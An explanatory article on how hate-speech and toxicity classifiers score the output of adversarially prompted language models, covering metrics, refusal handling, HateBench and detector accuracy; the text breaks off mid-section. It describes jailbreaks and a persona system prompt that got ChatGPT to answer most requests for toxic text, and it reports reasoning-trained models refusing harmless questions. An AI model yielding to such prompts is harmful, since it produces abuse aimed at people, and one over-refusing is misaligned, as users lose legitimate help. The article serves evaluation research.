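# Hate-speech classifiers as a measure of what adversarially prompted language models write

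## What is a hate-speech classifier, and why is it used to grade language models?

A hate-speech classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a number for how likely the text is to be hateful. Publishers and social platforms use classifiers to sort reader comments that are too numerous for human moderators to read one by one. Researchers who study the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them too. They try to provoke a model into writing hateful text, use a classifier to count how often they succeeded, and publish the count as a finding about the model. How reliable that finding is depends first on what the classifier's makers built it to recognise, which was usually something other than chatbot output.

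### Hate speech and toxicity

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. Much of the research follows this definition. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) adopted its wording in *HATEBENCH*, which tested eight detectors (another word for classifiers) on text that language models had written. The definition covers cartoons and gestures as well as words, but leaves out attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders and articles of faith. It therefore includes demeaning a church's members but not ridiculing the church's doctrine. It is not a legal standard, since international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

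Toxicity is a broader quality than hate speech. The term comes with Perspective API, the most widely used detector, which a Google unit named Jigsaw runs as an online service. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* applies it to any comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The comment does not have to involve a group identity. For example, an invented reply to a restaurant review, "This is the dumbest review I have ever read, please stop writing," is toxic because it is rude and might well drive the reviewer away, but it is not hate speech because it attacks one person for a bad review. Conversely, a courteous essay arguing that followers of some religion are unfit for public office is hate speech under the United Nations' definition, although it may contain no rude words.

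Hate-speech detectors need a limit on what counts as hate. In the guide to its moderation models, OpenAI classifies hateful content about chess players as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group.

### From labelled comments to a score

Perspective is a good example of how a detector is built. Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed the process in *The fabrics of machine moderation* from interviews, documentation and public code. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. They also marked whether it contained profanity, an insult, a threat, sexually explicit language or an attack on someone's identity. Jigsaw then merged the ratings into a single label per comment.

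Under their instructions, workers could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude *or* if it seemed likely to make someone leave. The published definition requires both, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, so the labels never quite matched the definition that users of the tool read.

Engineers then train a text model on the comments. The model produces a number for each comment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until the numbers come close to the human labels. After that, the model can score comments that nobody has rated. Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, described its first toxicity model as one that scores a text by its similarity to comments people have called toxic. Early versions converted each word into a string of numbers that stands for its meaning. *A New Generation of Perspective API*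 (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer model that works on the raw characters instead. In the paper's tests, it beat strong alternatives on emoji, mixed languages and disguised spelling. The makers of many free detectors save work by starting from BERT or RoBERTa, two small general-purpose language models, and training them further on labelled posts.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example of a comment that 7 out of 10 people call toxic, for which a system might predict a 70 per cent likelihood. A high score therefore means that readers are expected to agree, though newcomers often misread it as a direct measure of severity. A crude insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a far more dangerous text that half the raters would miss.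 In practice, the score is only a loose measure of agreement. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against an artificial collection, half toxic and half not, which resembles no real set of texts.

To turn scores into a count, a researcher picks a threshold, say 0.7, and treats every text that scores above it as toxic or hateful. A lower threshold flags more texts.

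### Four ways to be right or wrong

Suppose a language model has written 100 texts, human annotators have read them all, and a detector has scored them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, according to the annotators | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless, according to the annotators | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Prevalence is the true share of hateful texts, here 20 per cent. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of harmless texts that it does not flag (72 of 80, or 0.90). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful (16 of 24, or 0.67).

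F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.73. The F1 for the harmless class is 0.92, and the average of the two, 0.83, is the macro-averaged F1 that many papers report. This average is higher than 0.73 because harmless texts are plentiful and mostly easy to classify.

A safety study that relies on the detector alone would count 24 flagged texts and report a rate of 24 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Precision also changes with the prevalence of hateful texts. If only 10 of the 100 texts were hateful, the same recall and specificity would give 8 correct flags and 9 false ones, so more than half of the flagged texts would be harmless.

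The "true" labels are also somewhat uncertain, because they are other people's judgments. Shen and colleagues had two team members label each output and a third person settle disagreements. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.846 overall. It ranged from 0.961 for GPT-4's output to 0.610 for that of OPT, an older Meta model whose texts were longer.

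### Adversarial prompts and refusals

Developers train chat models to decline requests for hateful text, and an output that declines is called a refusal. An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes, or finds by automated search, to get the unwanted text anyway. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that surrounds the request with instructions meant to get past the model's safety training. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that a study counts as having produced the harmful output.

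In HateBench, language models wrote hate speech about five times as often when jailbroken. Shen and colleagues asked six models, all of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, for statements about 34 identity groups, first plainly and then with each of two jailbreaks. Annotators found hate in 340 of the 3,672 plain outputs (about 9 per cent) and 3,301 of the 7,344 jailbroken ones (about 45 per cent), although half of the requests asked for neutral or positive statements.

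The researchers removed 3,178 refusals from the outputs before testing any detector. That is sensible for testing detectors, but it raises the hateful share of the jailbroken outputs from 45 to 61 per cent. Leaving refusals in creates a different problem, because OpenAI warns that its moderation model can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content.

### The detectors in common use

Shen and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 62 English-language hate-speech detectors. Seven of them accounted for 97 per cent of the downloads in one month. The researchers excluded three of the seven, two because their definitions did not refer clearly to identity groups and one because it had no definition. The table lists the remaining four, along with Perspective, OpenAI's models and Detoxify, an open-source library that comes in two versions.

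| Detector | Maker | Training data | Stated definition of hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API ("identity attack" score) | Google Jigsaw | Comments rated by crowd workers, including Wikipedia discussions; data from partner publishers | Negative or hateful comments aimed at someone because of identity |
| OpenAI moderation ("hate" score) | OpenAI | Public web data, licensed data, de-identified user data, expert labels, synthetic examples | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate based on race, gender, religion, disability, caste and similar traits |
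| Detoxify Original | Unitary | Wikipedia comments | Same as Perspective's |
| Detoxify Unbiased | Unitary | Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments, a collection from a news-comment platform | Same as Perspective's |
| LFTW ("Learning from the Worst") | Meta | DynaHate: texts that people altered over four rounds to challenge the model | Abusive speech aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion |
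| TweetHate | TweetNLP | 13 collections of Twitter posts | Discriminatory or pejorative speech towards individuals or groups |
| HSBERT | Aselsan Research Center | Twitter posts | Targeting, threatening or inciting violence against people because of an identifying trait |
| BERT-HateXplain | CNeRG Lab | Posts from Twitter and Gab | Expressing hatred towards a group, or meaning to humiliate or insult its members |

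The definitions are close enough for a comparison, but a text could count as hate speech under one and not under another. HSBERT's definition emphasizes threats and violence, while TweetHate's includes mere contempt. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain also have a separate class for offensive language, which Shen and colleagues did not count as hate.

The choice of score also matters. Perspective and Detoxify each return several, and Shen and colleagues used "identity attack" because it is the closest to hate speech. Many other studies use the main toxicity score but then write about hate or safety. Hartmann and colleagues found that studies often don't acknowledge this mismatch.

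Nearly all the training data is text that people wrote to or about one another online. OpenAI's model is the main exception. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists data from OpenAI's own users and targeted synthetic text among the model's sources. Testing is needed to find out how well detectors trained on comments handle a chatbot's prose. The detectors are also less independent of each other than they appear in a table. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its agreement with Perspective about a text is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent detectors would be.

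### How a comment filter became a yardstick

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The group left convinced that abuse makes people give up on conversations, which probably explains why Perspective's definition of toxicity mentions leaving a discussion. The *New York Times* became a partner and shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. Publishers used the scores to order the queue for their moderators or to warn commenters before they posted. Jigsaw advised against moderation without human involvement because machine-learning models always make some mistakes.

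A few years later, in 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington published RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of sentence openings chosen to elicit toxic continuations from language models. The tester feeds the openings to a model, collects the completions and sends them to Perspective. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that this had become the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models, and she named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the users. She was describing her own product, but academic work supports her claim. Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a widely cited suite of tests, also included Perspective. OpenAI launched its own tool, the Moderation API, in 2022, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal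 moderation model* (2024), and Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI used the tool to measure toxic output from GPT-4 before release.

Researchers chose Perspective largely because it was convenient. Hartmann and colleagues note that it was free, took plain text and returned a single number in about a tenth of a second, and that Jigsaw would raise a user's quota on request. It also had Google's name on it and more documentation than most commercial tools. In real-world tests it did better than academic hate-speech models, though poorly in absolute terms. Once the big benchmarks relied on it, anyone who wanted to compare a new model with older ones had a reason to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted it because it had become the common point of reference, not necessarily because it was the most valid tool available.

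Perspective API was heavily used outside research, though the figures differ. Hartmann and colleagues cite a peak of 500 million requests a day, from a 2021 Jigsaw statement, while Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* claims almost two billion uses a day and more than 1,000 partners.

Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for testing hate-speech or toxicity detection, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discourse, and 29 to filter language models' training data. The remaining 18 were critiques of the tool. The total is probably more reliable than the breakdown. When a language model was used to check the first author's sorting, its labels matched his or hers on whether a paper used Perspective in 97 per cent of cases,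 but on the type of use in only 80 per cent.

 The total is therefore firmer than the breakdown, and neither figure includes the tests that companies run and never publish.

The 61 evaluation papers use Perspective's scores as evidence of how a language model behaves, so anything the tool misses or wrongly flags affects their results. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective over the years without publishing a changelog or letting researchers stay on an earlier version. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026, after which outside researchers will be unable to repeat those measurements.

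## How are the outputs of an adversarially prompted model scored?

Most studies that score a language model with a toxicity or hate-speech detector follow the same steps. The researchers choose prompts, collect one or more outputs for each, decide what to do with refusals and long texts, run the detector on what remains, and reduce thousands of scores to one or two numbers. The choices made at each step can change the result a great deal.

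*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) found that 4.2 per cent of outputs from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, were toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) had found that 48 per cent of harmless prompts led GPT-2 to produce at least one toxic output in 25 tries. Both studies took their prompts from the same collection and scored outputs with Perspective, using a threshold of 0.5. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of outputs and the second is a share of prompts.

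### Choosing the prompts

Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and so on) and cut each one in half. The first half became a prompt for the tested model to continue. This gave about 22,000 toxic prompts, with scores of at least 0.5, and 77,000 non-toxic ones. They scored the model's continuation separately from the prompt, since a toxic prompt would otherwise raise the continuation's score.

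Toxic sentences are rare online, so drawing equally from the four quarters makes the collection much more toxic than ordinary text. This works for comparing several models on the same prompts, but the resulting rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will meet toxic text.

These sentence openings were not written to break a model, but later researchers made the test adversarial by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's message. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, ran their models with system prompts that were neutral, that demanded toxic language and that forbade it. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, told ChatGPT to speak like a particular person, such as a dictator or a journalist. Some attacks search for prompts automatically, using the detector's score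 as a guide.

The wording of the request also affects the score. In the ChatGPT study, answers scored 0.13 on average when the researchers asked for something good about a topic, 0.17 when the request was neutral, 0.28 when they asked for something bad and 0.32 when they asked for something toxic. If a study reports only the last figure, readers need to know that the model was asked for toxic text before they compare that figure with other scores.

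### Drawing several outputs per prompt

A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness, so the same prompt produces different outputs each time. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They used nucleus sampling, in which the model chooses at random among the most likely tokens that together account for 90 per cent of the probability.

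Any score based on a model's worst output depends heavily on how many outputs are sampled. Gehman and colleagues also had five models write without a prompt and estimated the highest score to expect in batches of different sizes. For GPT-2, it rose from 0.44 in a batch of 25 texts to 0.65 in a batch of 100. For most of the five models, it passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

Large samples take a long time to score. Drawing 25 outputs for each of 100,000 prompts produces 2.5 million texts per model. Surana and colleagues report a limit of one request per second on Perspective's free tier, and at that rate scoring them all would take about four weeks. Jigsaw granted higher quotas, but most later studies still used smaller samples. Deshpande and colleagues drew five answers for each combination of persona and topic, and one continuation for each of 2,000 sentence openings. Surana and colleagues drew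 one continuation per prompt.

### Keeping or removing refusals

The models of 2020 continued whatever text they received, so Gehman and colleagues had no refusals to score. Modern chat models refuse many requests. These refusals are usually polite and get low scores, so they count as harmless outputs unless the researchers remove them.

Including refusals in the scoring measures how often an attack gets toxic text out of the model, while excluding them measures how toxic the model's text is when it doesn't refuse. Both measures are reasonable, but a paper needs to state which one it used because the results can differ widely, as they did for the jailbroken outputs in HateBench.

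Deshpande and colleagues reported both a toxicity score and a "probability of responding", the share of requests that ChatGPT answered. To compute this share, a program searched each output for eight refusal patterns. Six were openings, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot or will not do something. The other two were the phrases "language model" and "model language" anywhere in the text. The researchers read 200 outputs and found that the patterns matched every refusal and no real answer.

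That is a decent check, though finding no errors in a sample of 200 is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. It also applies only to ChatGPT as it was in March 2023. If another model refused in words that don't match these patterns, the refusal would count as an answer, and a response that apologised but then complied would count as a refusal.

The toxicity of a model's answers and the share of requests it answers can move in opposite directions. When the researchers changed their request from "something bad" to "something toxic", toxicity rose from 0.28 to 0.32, but the share of requests answered fell from 75 to 55 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the toxicity a user would receive if refusals counted as zero, which is 0.21 for the first wording and 0.18 for the second. The estimate is rough because the toxicity figure is based on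 the worst of several answers. The more explicit request therefore looks like the stronger attack only if refusals are left out.

Test suites have to decide separately for each test how to score outputs that don't answer the prompt. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests on a model. The platform first flags refusals, off-topic outputs and statements that the model doesn't know, then scores them by the rules of each test. A refusal to explain how to make a bomb passes a safety test, while a refusal to answer a harmless question fails a test for excessive caution.

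### Cutting long outputs and scoring them

Twenty tokens is about one short sentence, while a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, so the researcher has to decide how much of it to run through the detector. Cutting the answer short is easy and keeps lengths equal, but it can remove the toxic part, or a sentence rejecting a slur quoted just before it. Longer outputs also leave more room for toxic text. A toxicity rate for 20-token continuations is therefore hard to compare with one for the 150-word continuations that Kini and colleagues requested.

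Researchers can also split the answer into sentences and score each one. If an answer's three sentences score 0.10, 0.80 and 0.15, a researcher who keeps the highest score records 0.80 and counts the answer as toxic, while one who averages the scores records 0.35 and counts it as harmless. Scoring the whole answer at once would give another number.

Some models reason before they answer, writing a long working text that users may never see, so researchers must also choose whether to score that text. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers. That fits a study of what reaches the user, but it leaves out any toxic text in the reasoning.

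The detector then returns its scores, and the researcher picks one. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective's main toxicity score, as most later researchers have, so their results concern toxicity in general, not hate speech in particular. They also compared Perspective's verdicts with their own, which matched on 88 per cent of 100 web documents and 80 per cent of 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgments and Perspective's score was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

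The last step before calculating the results is to apply a threshold to the classifier's scores. The usual threshold is 0.5, which *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a study of ways to make models less toxic, also uses. This value is a convention, and others are also used.

### Four ways to turn scores into a result

Suppose a study has k outputs for each of N prompts. Let sᵢⱼ be the score of output j for prompt i, and let t be the threshold. The expression [sᵢⱼ ≥ t] equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

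| Metric | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ | The average output |
| Share above threshold | (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ [sᵢⱼ ≥ t] | The fraction of outputs that count as toxic |
| Expected maximum toxicity | (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ | The worst of k outputs, averaged over prompts |
| Toxicity probability | (1/N) Σᵢ [maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ t] | The fraction of prompts with at least one toxic output in k |

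Gehman and colleagues introduced the last two for prompted text, with k = 25 and t = 0.5.

Here is an invented set of two prompts with four outputs each. Two of the outputs to prompt B are refusals.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 (refusal) | 0.05 (refusal) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

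With a threshold of 0.5, the four metrics come out as follows.

| Metric | All eight outputs | Without the two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.20 / 8 = 0.275 | 2.10 / 6 = 0.35 |
| Share above threshold | 1 / 8 = 12.5% | 1 / 6 = 16.7% |
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.90 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Toxicity probability | 1 / 2 = 50% | 50% |

The model wrote one toxic text out of eight, which an author could correctly report as 12.5 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on the metric. Removing the refusals raises the first two metrics, because the denominator shrinks from eight to six. It rarely changes the other two, because a refusal is almost never the worst output for its prompt.

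That protection fails when a model refuses the same prompt every time. If all four outputs to prompt B were refusals and the researcher dropped them, prompt B would be excluded from the results. Expected maximum toxicity would then be 0.90 and toxicity probability 100 per cent, both computed from prompt A alone. The better a model is at refusing, the more prompts are excluded this way, leaving only those on which it behaved worst.

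### Why 4 per cent and 48 per cent can both be right

If each output has the same chance p of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic output in k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With Surana and colleagues' figure of 4.2 per cent for GPT-2, that chance would be 66 per cent for 25 outputs, whereas Gehman and colleagues observed 48 per cent.

The formula gives too high a figure because some prompts nearly always lead to toxic text and others hardly ever do. Once a prompt has produced one toxic output, further ones add nothing to the count. Toxic outputs do cluster on certain prompts, since Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 that drew at least one output scoring 0.9 from each of their five unmodified models.

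The number of draws accounts for most of the gap. A per-output rate of 2.6 per cent would produce Gehman and colleagues' 48 per cent, even if all prompts were alike. Other differences between the two studies may contribute. Surana and colleagues describe their prompts as non-toxic in one place and as a mixture in another, and Jigsaw may have changed Perspective in the six years between the studies.

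A metric's name does not reliably indicate what it measures. The "toxicity" that Deshpande and colleagues report for ChatGPT's answers about a topic is an expected maximum score over five outputs. *SGM* (2025), which tests a method for making image-and-text models safer, plots one minus the mean score, so higher is better. In Kini and colleagues' study, a toxicity of 42 per cent is a mean score of 0.42, not the share of outputs that were toxic.

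*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) defines "toxicity probability" as the average score of the outputs, but the reported results don't fit that definition. For Mistral 7B on toxic prompts, the paper gives an expected maximum of 0.86 and a toxicity probability of 99.5 per cent, and an average cannot be higher than the maximum. The second figure is probably the share of prompts or outputs that passed a threshold, in which case the definition is a mistake. A reader who relied on it would misunderstand the main result.

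### RealToxicityPrompts and HELM

RealToxicityPrompts tested text predictors without safety training, so its results are dated. They are still worth knowing because many later studies copied its design. The table gives expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability over 25 outputs. CTRL is a model that imitates a chosen type of source, here web pages or Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Probability, toxic prompts | Probability, non-toxic prompts |
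|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The type of prompt matters far more than the model. GPT-3 did no better than GPT-2, although it was more than a thousand times the size. The results in the last column were surprising at the time, because about half of the harmless sentence openings led to toxic text at least once in 25 tries, even with a model set to write like Wikipedia.

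Gehman and colleagues then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the probability for non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. Further training on non-toxic web text lowered it to 0.23, and PPLM, a method that steers the model as it writes, lowered it to 0.17. But PPLM took 14 seconds per output, so the researchers drew only 10 outputs per prompt instead of 25. The worst of 10 outputs tends to be milder than the worst of 25, so part of PPLM's lead may come from the smaller sample.

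Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) followed in 2022 and added to Perspective's credibility. Deshpande and colleagues defend their own use of Perspective by noting that HELM's developers discussed possible problems with the tool and still recommended it for large-scale analysis.

### The persona study of ChatGPT

Deshpande and colleagues' study is the best-known application of the method to a chatbot, but it is also dated, because it tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. The researchers assigned the model 90 personas. Most were historical figures, and the rest were ordinary names and bare descriptions such as "a good person". They had the model say something as each persona about more than 120 topics, including countries, religions, races, professions and political organisations, which produced 324,450 answers. The model also continued 2,000 openings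 from RealToxicityPrompts as each persona, which added 180,000 texts, for a total of just over half a million.

The table shows part of the results. The first column gives the average, across topics, of the highest score among the five answers on each topic. The last column gives the average score of single continuations.

| Persona | Toxicity of answers about topics | Share of requests answered | Toxicity of continuations |
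|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The headline finding is a sixfold rise in toxicity, from 0.11 to 0.64. The change in refusals is at least as striking. Without a persona, ChatGPT answered 13 per cent of the requests for toxic text, and as "a bad person" it answered almost all of them. A single system prompt removed most of the effect of its safety training. A study that excluded refusals without reporting them would have shown only the rise in toxicity.

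The two toxicity columns differ mostly because of how the scores were produced. When prompted to speak as a dictator, ChatGPT scored 0.40 on topics and 0.16 on continuations. The first figure is based on the most toxic of five answers to a request for something bad, and the second on one answer to a sentence opening that may be harmless. Anyone who quotes the study should state which column the number comes from.

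These scores also do not measure hate speech, because an insult to any topic raises the average, and the topics included professions, forms of government and verbs such as "walking". Answers about professions scored higher (0.30) than answers about races (0.22). The study shows convincingly that a persona could make ChatGPT abusive, but finding out how often the abuse was hateful would require a different analysis.

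### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The method is still used in Deniz and colleagues' aiXamine, a platform that has tested more than 50 models. One of its tests uses 946 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scores the outputs with Perspective. Like most of the platform's tests, it reports the share of outputs that pass, so higher is better. The platform then averages this result with those of five other tests, each with its own prompts and judge, into a single score for safety and alignment. The average is convenient for ranking models, but it can hide a poor result on the Perspective test if a model does well on the other five.

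Surana and colleagues' 2026 study tested whether DExperts, a 2021 method for making a model less toxic, works as its developers claimed. DExperts runs two extra copies of GPT-2 alongside the main one, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. At each step it multiplies the main model's probability for a token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, with the ratio raised to the power 1.5 in this study. This makes the main model less likely to produce tokens that have a higher probability under the anti-expert than under the expert. The toxic share of outputs fell from 4.2 per cent to zero, while the time per output rose from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

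The researchers then switched to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that demean minorities without using slurs. With these prompts, 1.5 per cent of DExperts' outputs reached the threshold. Surana and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works less well against subtle hate. The experiment can't establish this, though it may be true, because they allowed 30 tokens per output instead of 20 and ran this test only with DExperts switched on, so there is no rate for plain GPT-2 to compare it with. They also don't state how many prompts they used, so it is hard to judge how reliable a rate of zero is. As they acknowledge, Perspective may also miss implicit hate, in which case the true share would be higher than 1.5 per cent.

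Zhang and colleagues tested seven open models released between 2022 and 2024. They report a toxicity probability, though it is unclear exactly what this measures. With toxic prompts, it was 98.8 per cent for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 62.8 per cent for the instruction-trained version. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 99.5 and 79.3 per cent. With non-toxic prompts, both instruction-trained models stayed below 5 per cent. Instruction training helps, but these models still often write toxic text when given toxic prompts.

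Kini and colleagues compared small chat models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) with versions trained to reason by imitating written-out reasoning, by reinforcement learning (reward for good answers), or by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. All the models continued 1,200 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives their mean scores.

| Models | Neutral system prompt | System prompt that forbids toxic text |
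|---|---|---|
| Chat models before reasoning training | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Imitation of written reasoning | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The models that had learned by imitation were more than twice as toxic as the chat models, and an explicit ban made almost no difference to them. Yet they had also become far more likely to refuse harmless questions. Their refusal rate on a set of simple moral judgments rose from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent. A high refusal rate on one set of prompts therefore does not guarantee low toxicity on another. The comparison between the three kinds of training is less reliable, because the reinforcement-learning group contained only models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, while the other groups included models of up to 14 billion.

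Results for the largest commercial models are harder to find. Kini and colleagues list what developers evaluated at release, and they mark toxicity as missing for every model, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The list isn't fully reliable, because they also mark toxicity as missing for GPT-4, while Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI measured GPT-4's toxic output before release. Still, the list suggests that developers now give this measurement little space in their reports and prefer broader tests of safety and bias.

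Some researchers have begun to replace the detector but keep the rest of the procedure. *TriEval* (2026), a low-cost set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, uses a language model to judge the outputs, on the grounds that Perspective can change between versions and make results impossible to reproduce.

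## How accurate are the detectors on text written by language models?

Most detectors were trained on comments that people wrote online, so using them on a chatbot's output assumes that they also work on model-written text. Shen and colleagues built HateBench to test that assumption and presented it at USENIX Security in August 2025. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and detectors. The best detectors classify about 85 per cent of model-written texts correctly, but accuracy differs widely from one language model to the next. Most errors are false alarms, in which a detector flags a harmless text.

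### How HateBench works

Shen and colleagues wrote six one-line requests, three for something neutral or positive about a group and three for something negative, harmful or toxic. The 34 groups are defined by ethnicity, religion, citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation or disability, and include majorities such as men, Christians and heterosexuals.

The six models produced 6 × 34 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 11,016 outputs, with three repeats in each of three conditions (plain and two jailbreaks). Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other four (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) were open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

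The eight detectors scored the 7,838 outputs that were not refusals. The human labellers had marked 3,641 of them (46 per cent) as hateful and 4,197 as harmless.

The requests were deliberately simple. Shen and colleagues regard this as the best case for the detectors, because nobody had asked the models for hate that is hard to recognise.

### Results for the eight detectors

The table gives the overall results, with F1 macro-averaged. Shen and colleagues don't report specificity, but it can be calculated from precision, recall and the sizes of the two classes.

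| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.92 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.807 | 0.81 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.81 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.774 | 0.78 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.895 | 0.715 | 0.69 |
| Detoxify Original | 0.782 | 0.858 | 0.724 | 0.72 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.814 | 0.704 | 0.70 |
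| Detoxify Unbiased | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.691 | 0.71 |

TweetHate and OpenAI's moderation model have almost the same F1, but TweetHate misses more hateful texts (about 700, compared with about 380) and flags fewer harmless ones (about 360, compared with about 780). A researcher who wants to find as many hateful outputs as possible would therefore prefer OpenAI's model, while one who wants fewer false flags would prefer TweetHate.

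TweetHate is the only one of the eight detectors with more misses than false alarms. Perspective misses about 480 hateful texts and flags about 920 harmless ones, or 22 per cent of the harmless texts in the set. HSBERT catches nine out of ten hateful texts but also flags nearly a third of the harmless ones.

Shen and colleagues think these results support the common practice of checking language models with such detectors. That seems fair for roughly comparing models that write similar text, but it's harder to defend when the models write differently, because the averages hide large differences between models.

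### Why Perspective did worse on GPT-4

The next table shows the macro-averaged F1 of four detectors on text from each language model. The last column shows their F1 on comments written by people.

| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | Baichuan2 | Dolly2 | OPT | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.917 | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.909 | 0.899 | 0.852 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
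| LFTW | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.892 | 0.895 | 0.784 | 0.687 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.679 |

Perspective scored 0.878 on text written by GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text written by GPT-4, and the score of OpenAI's own moderation model dropped by almost as much. Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the drops.

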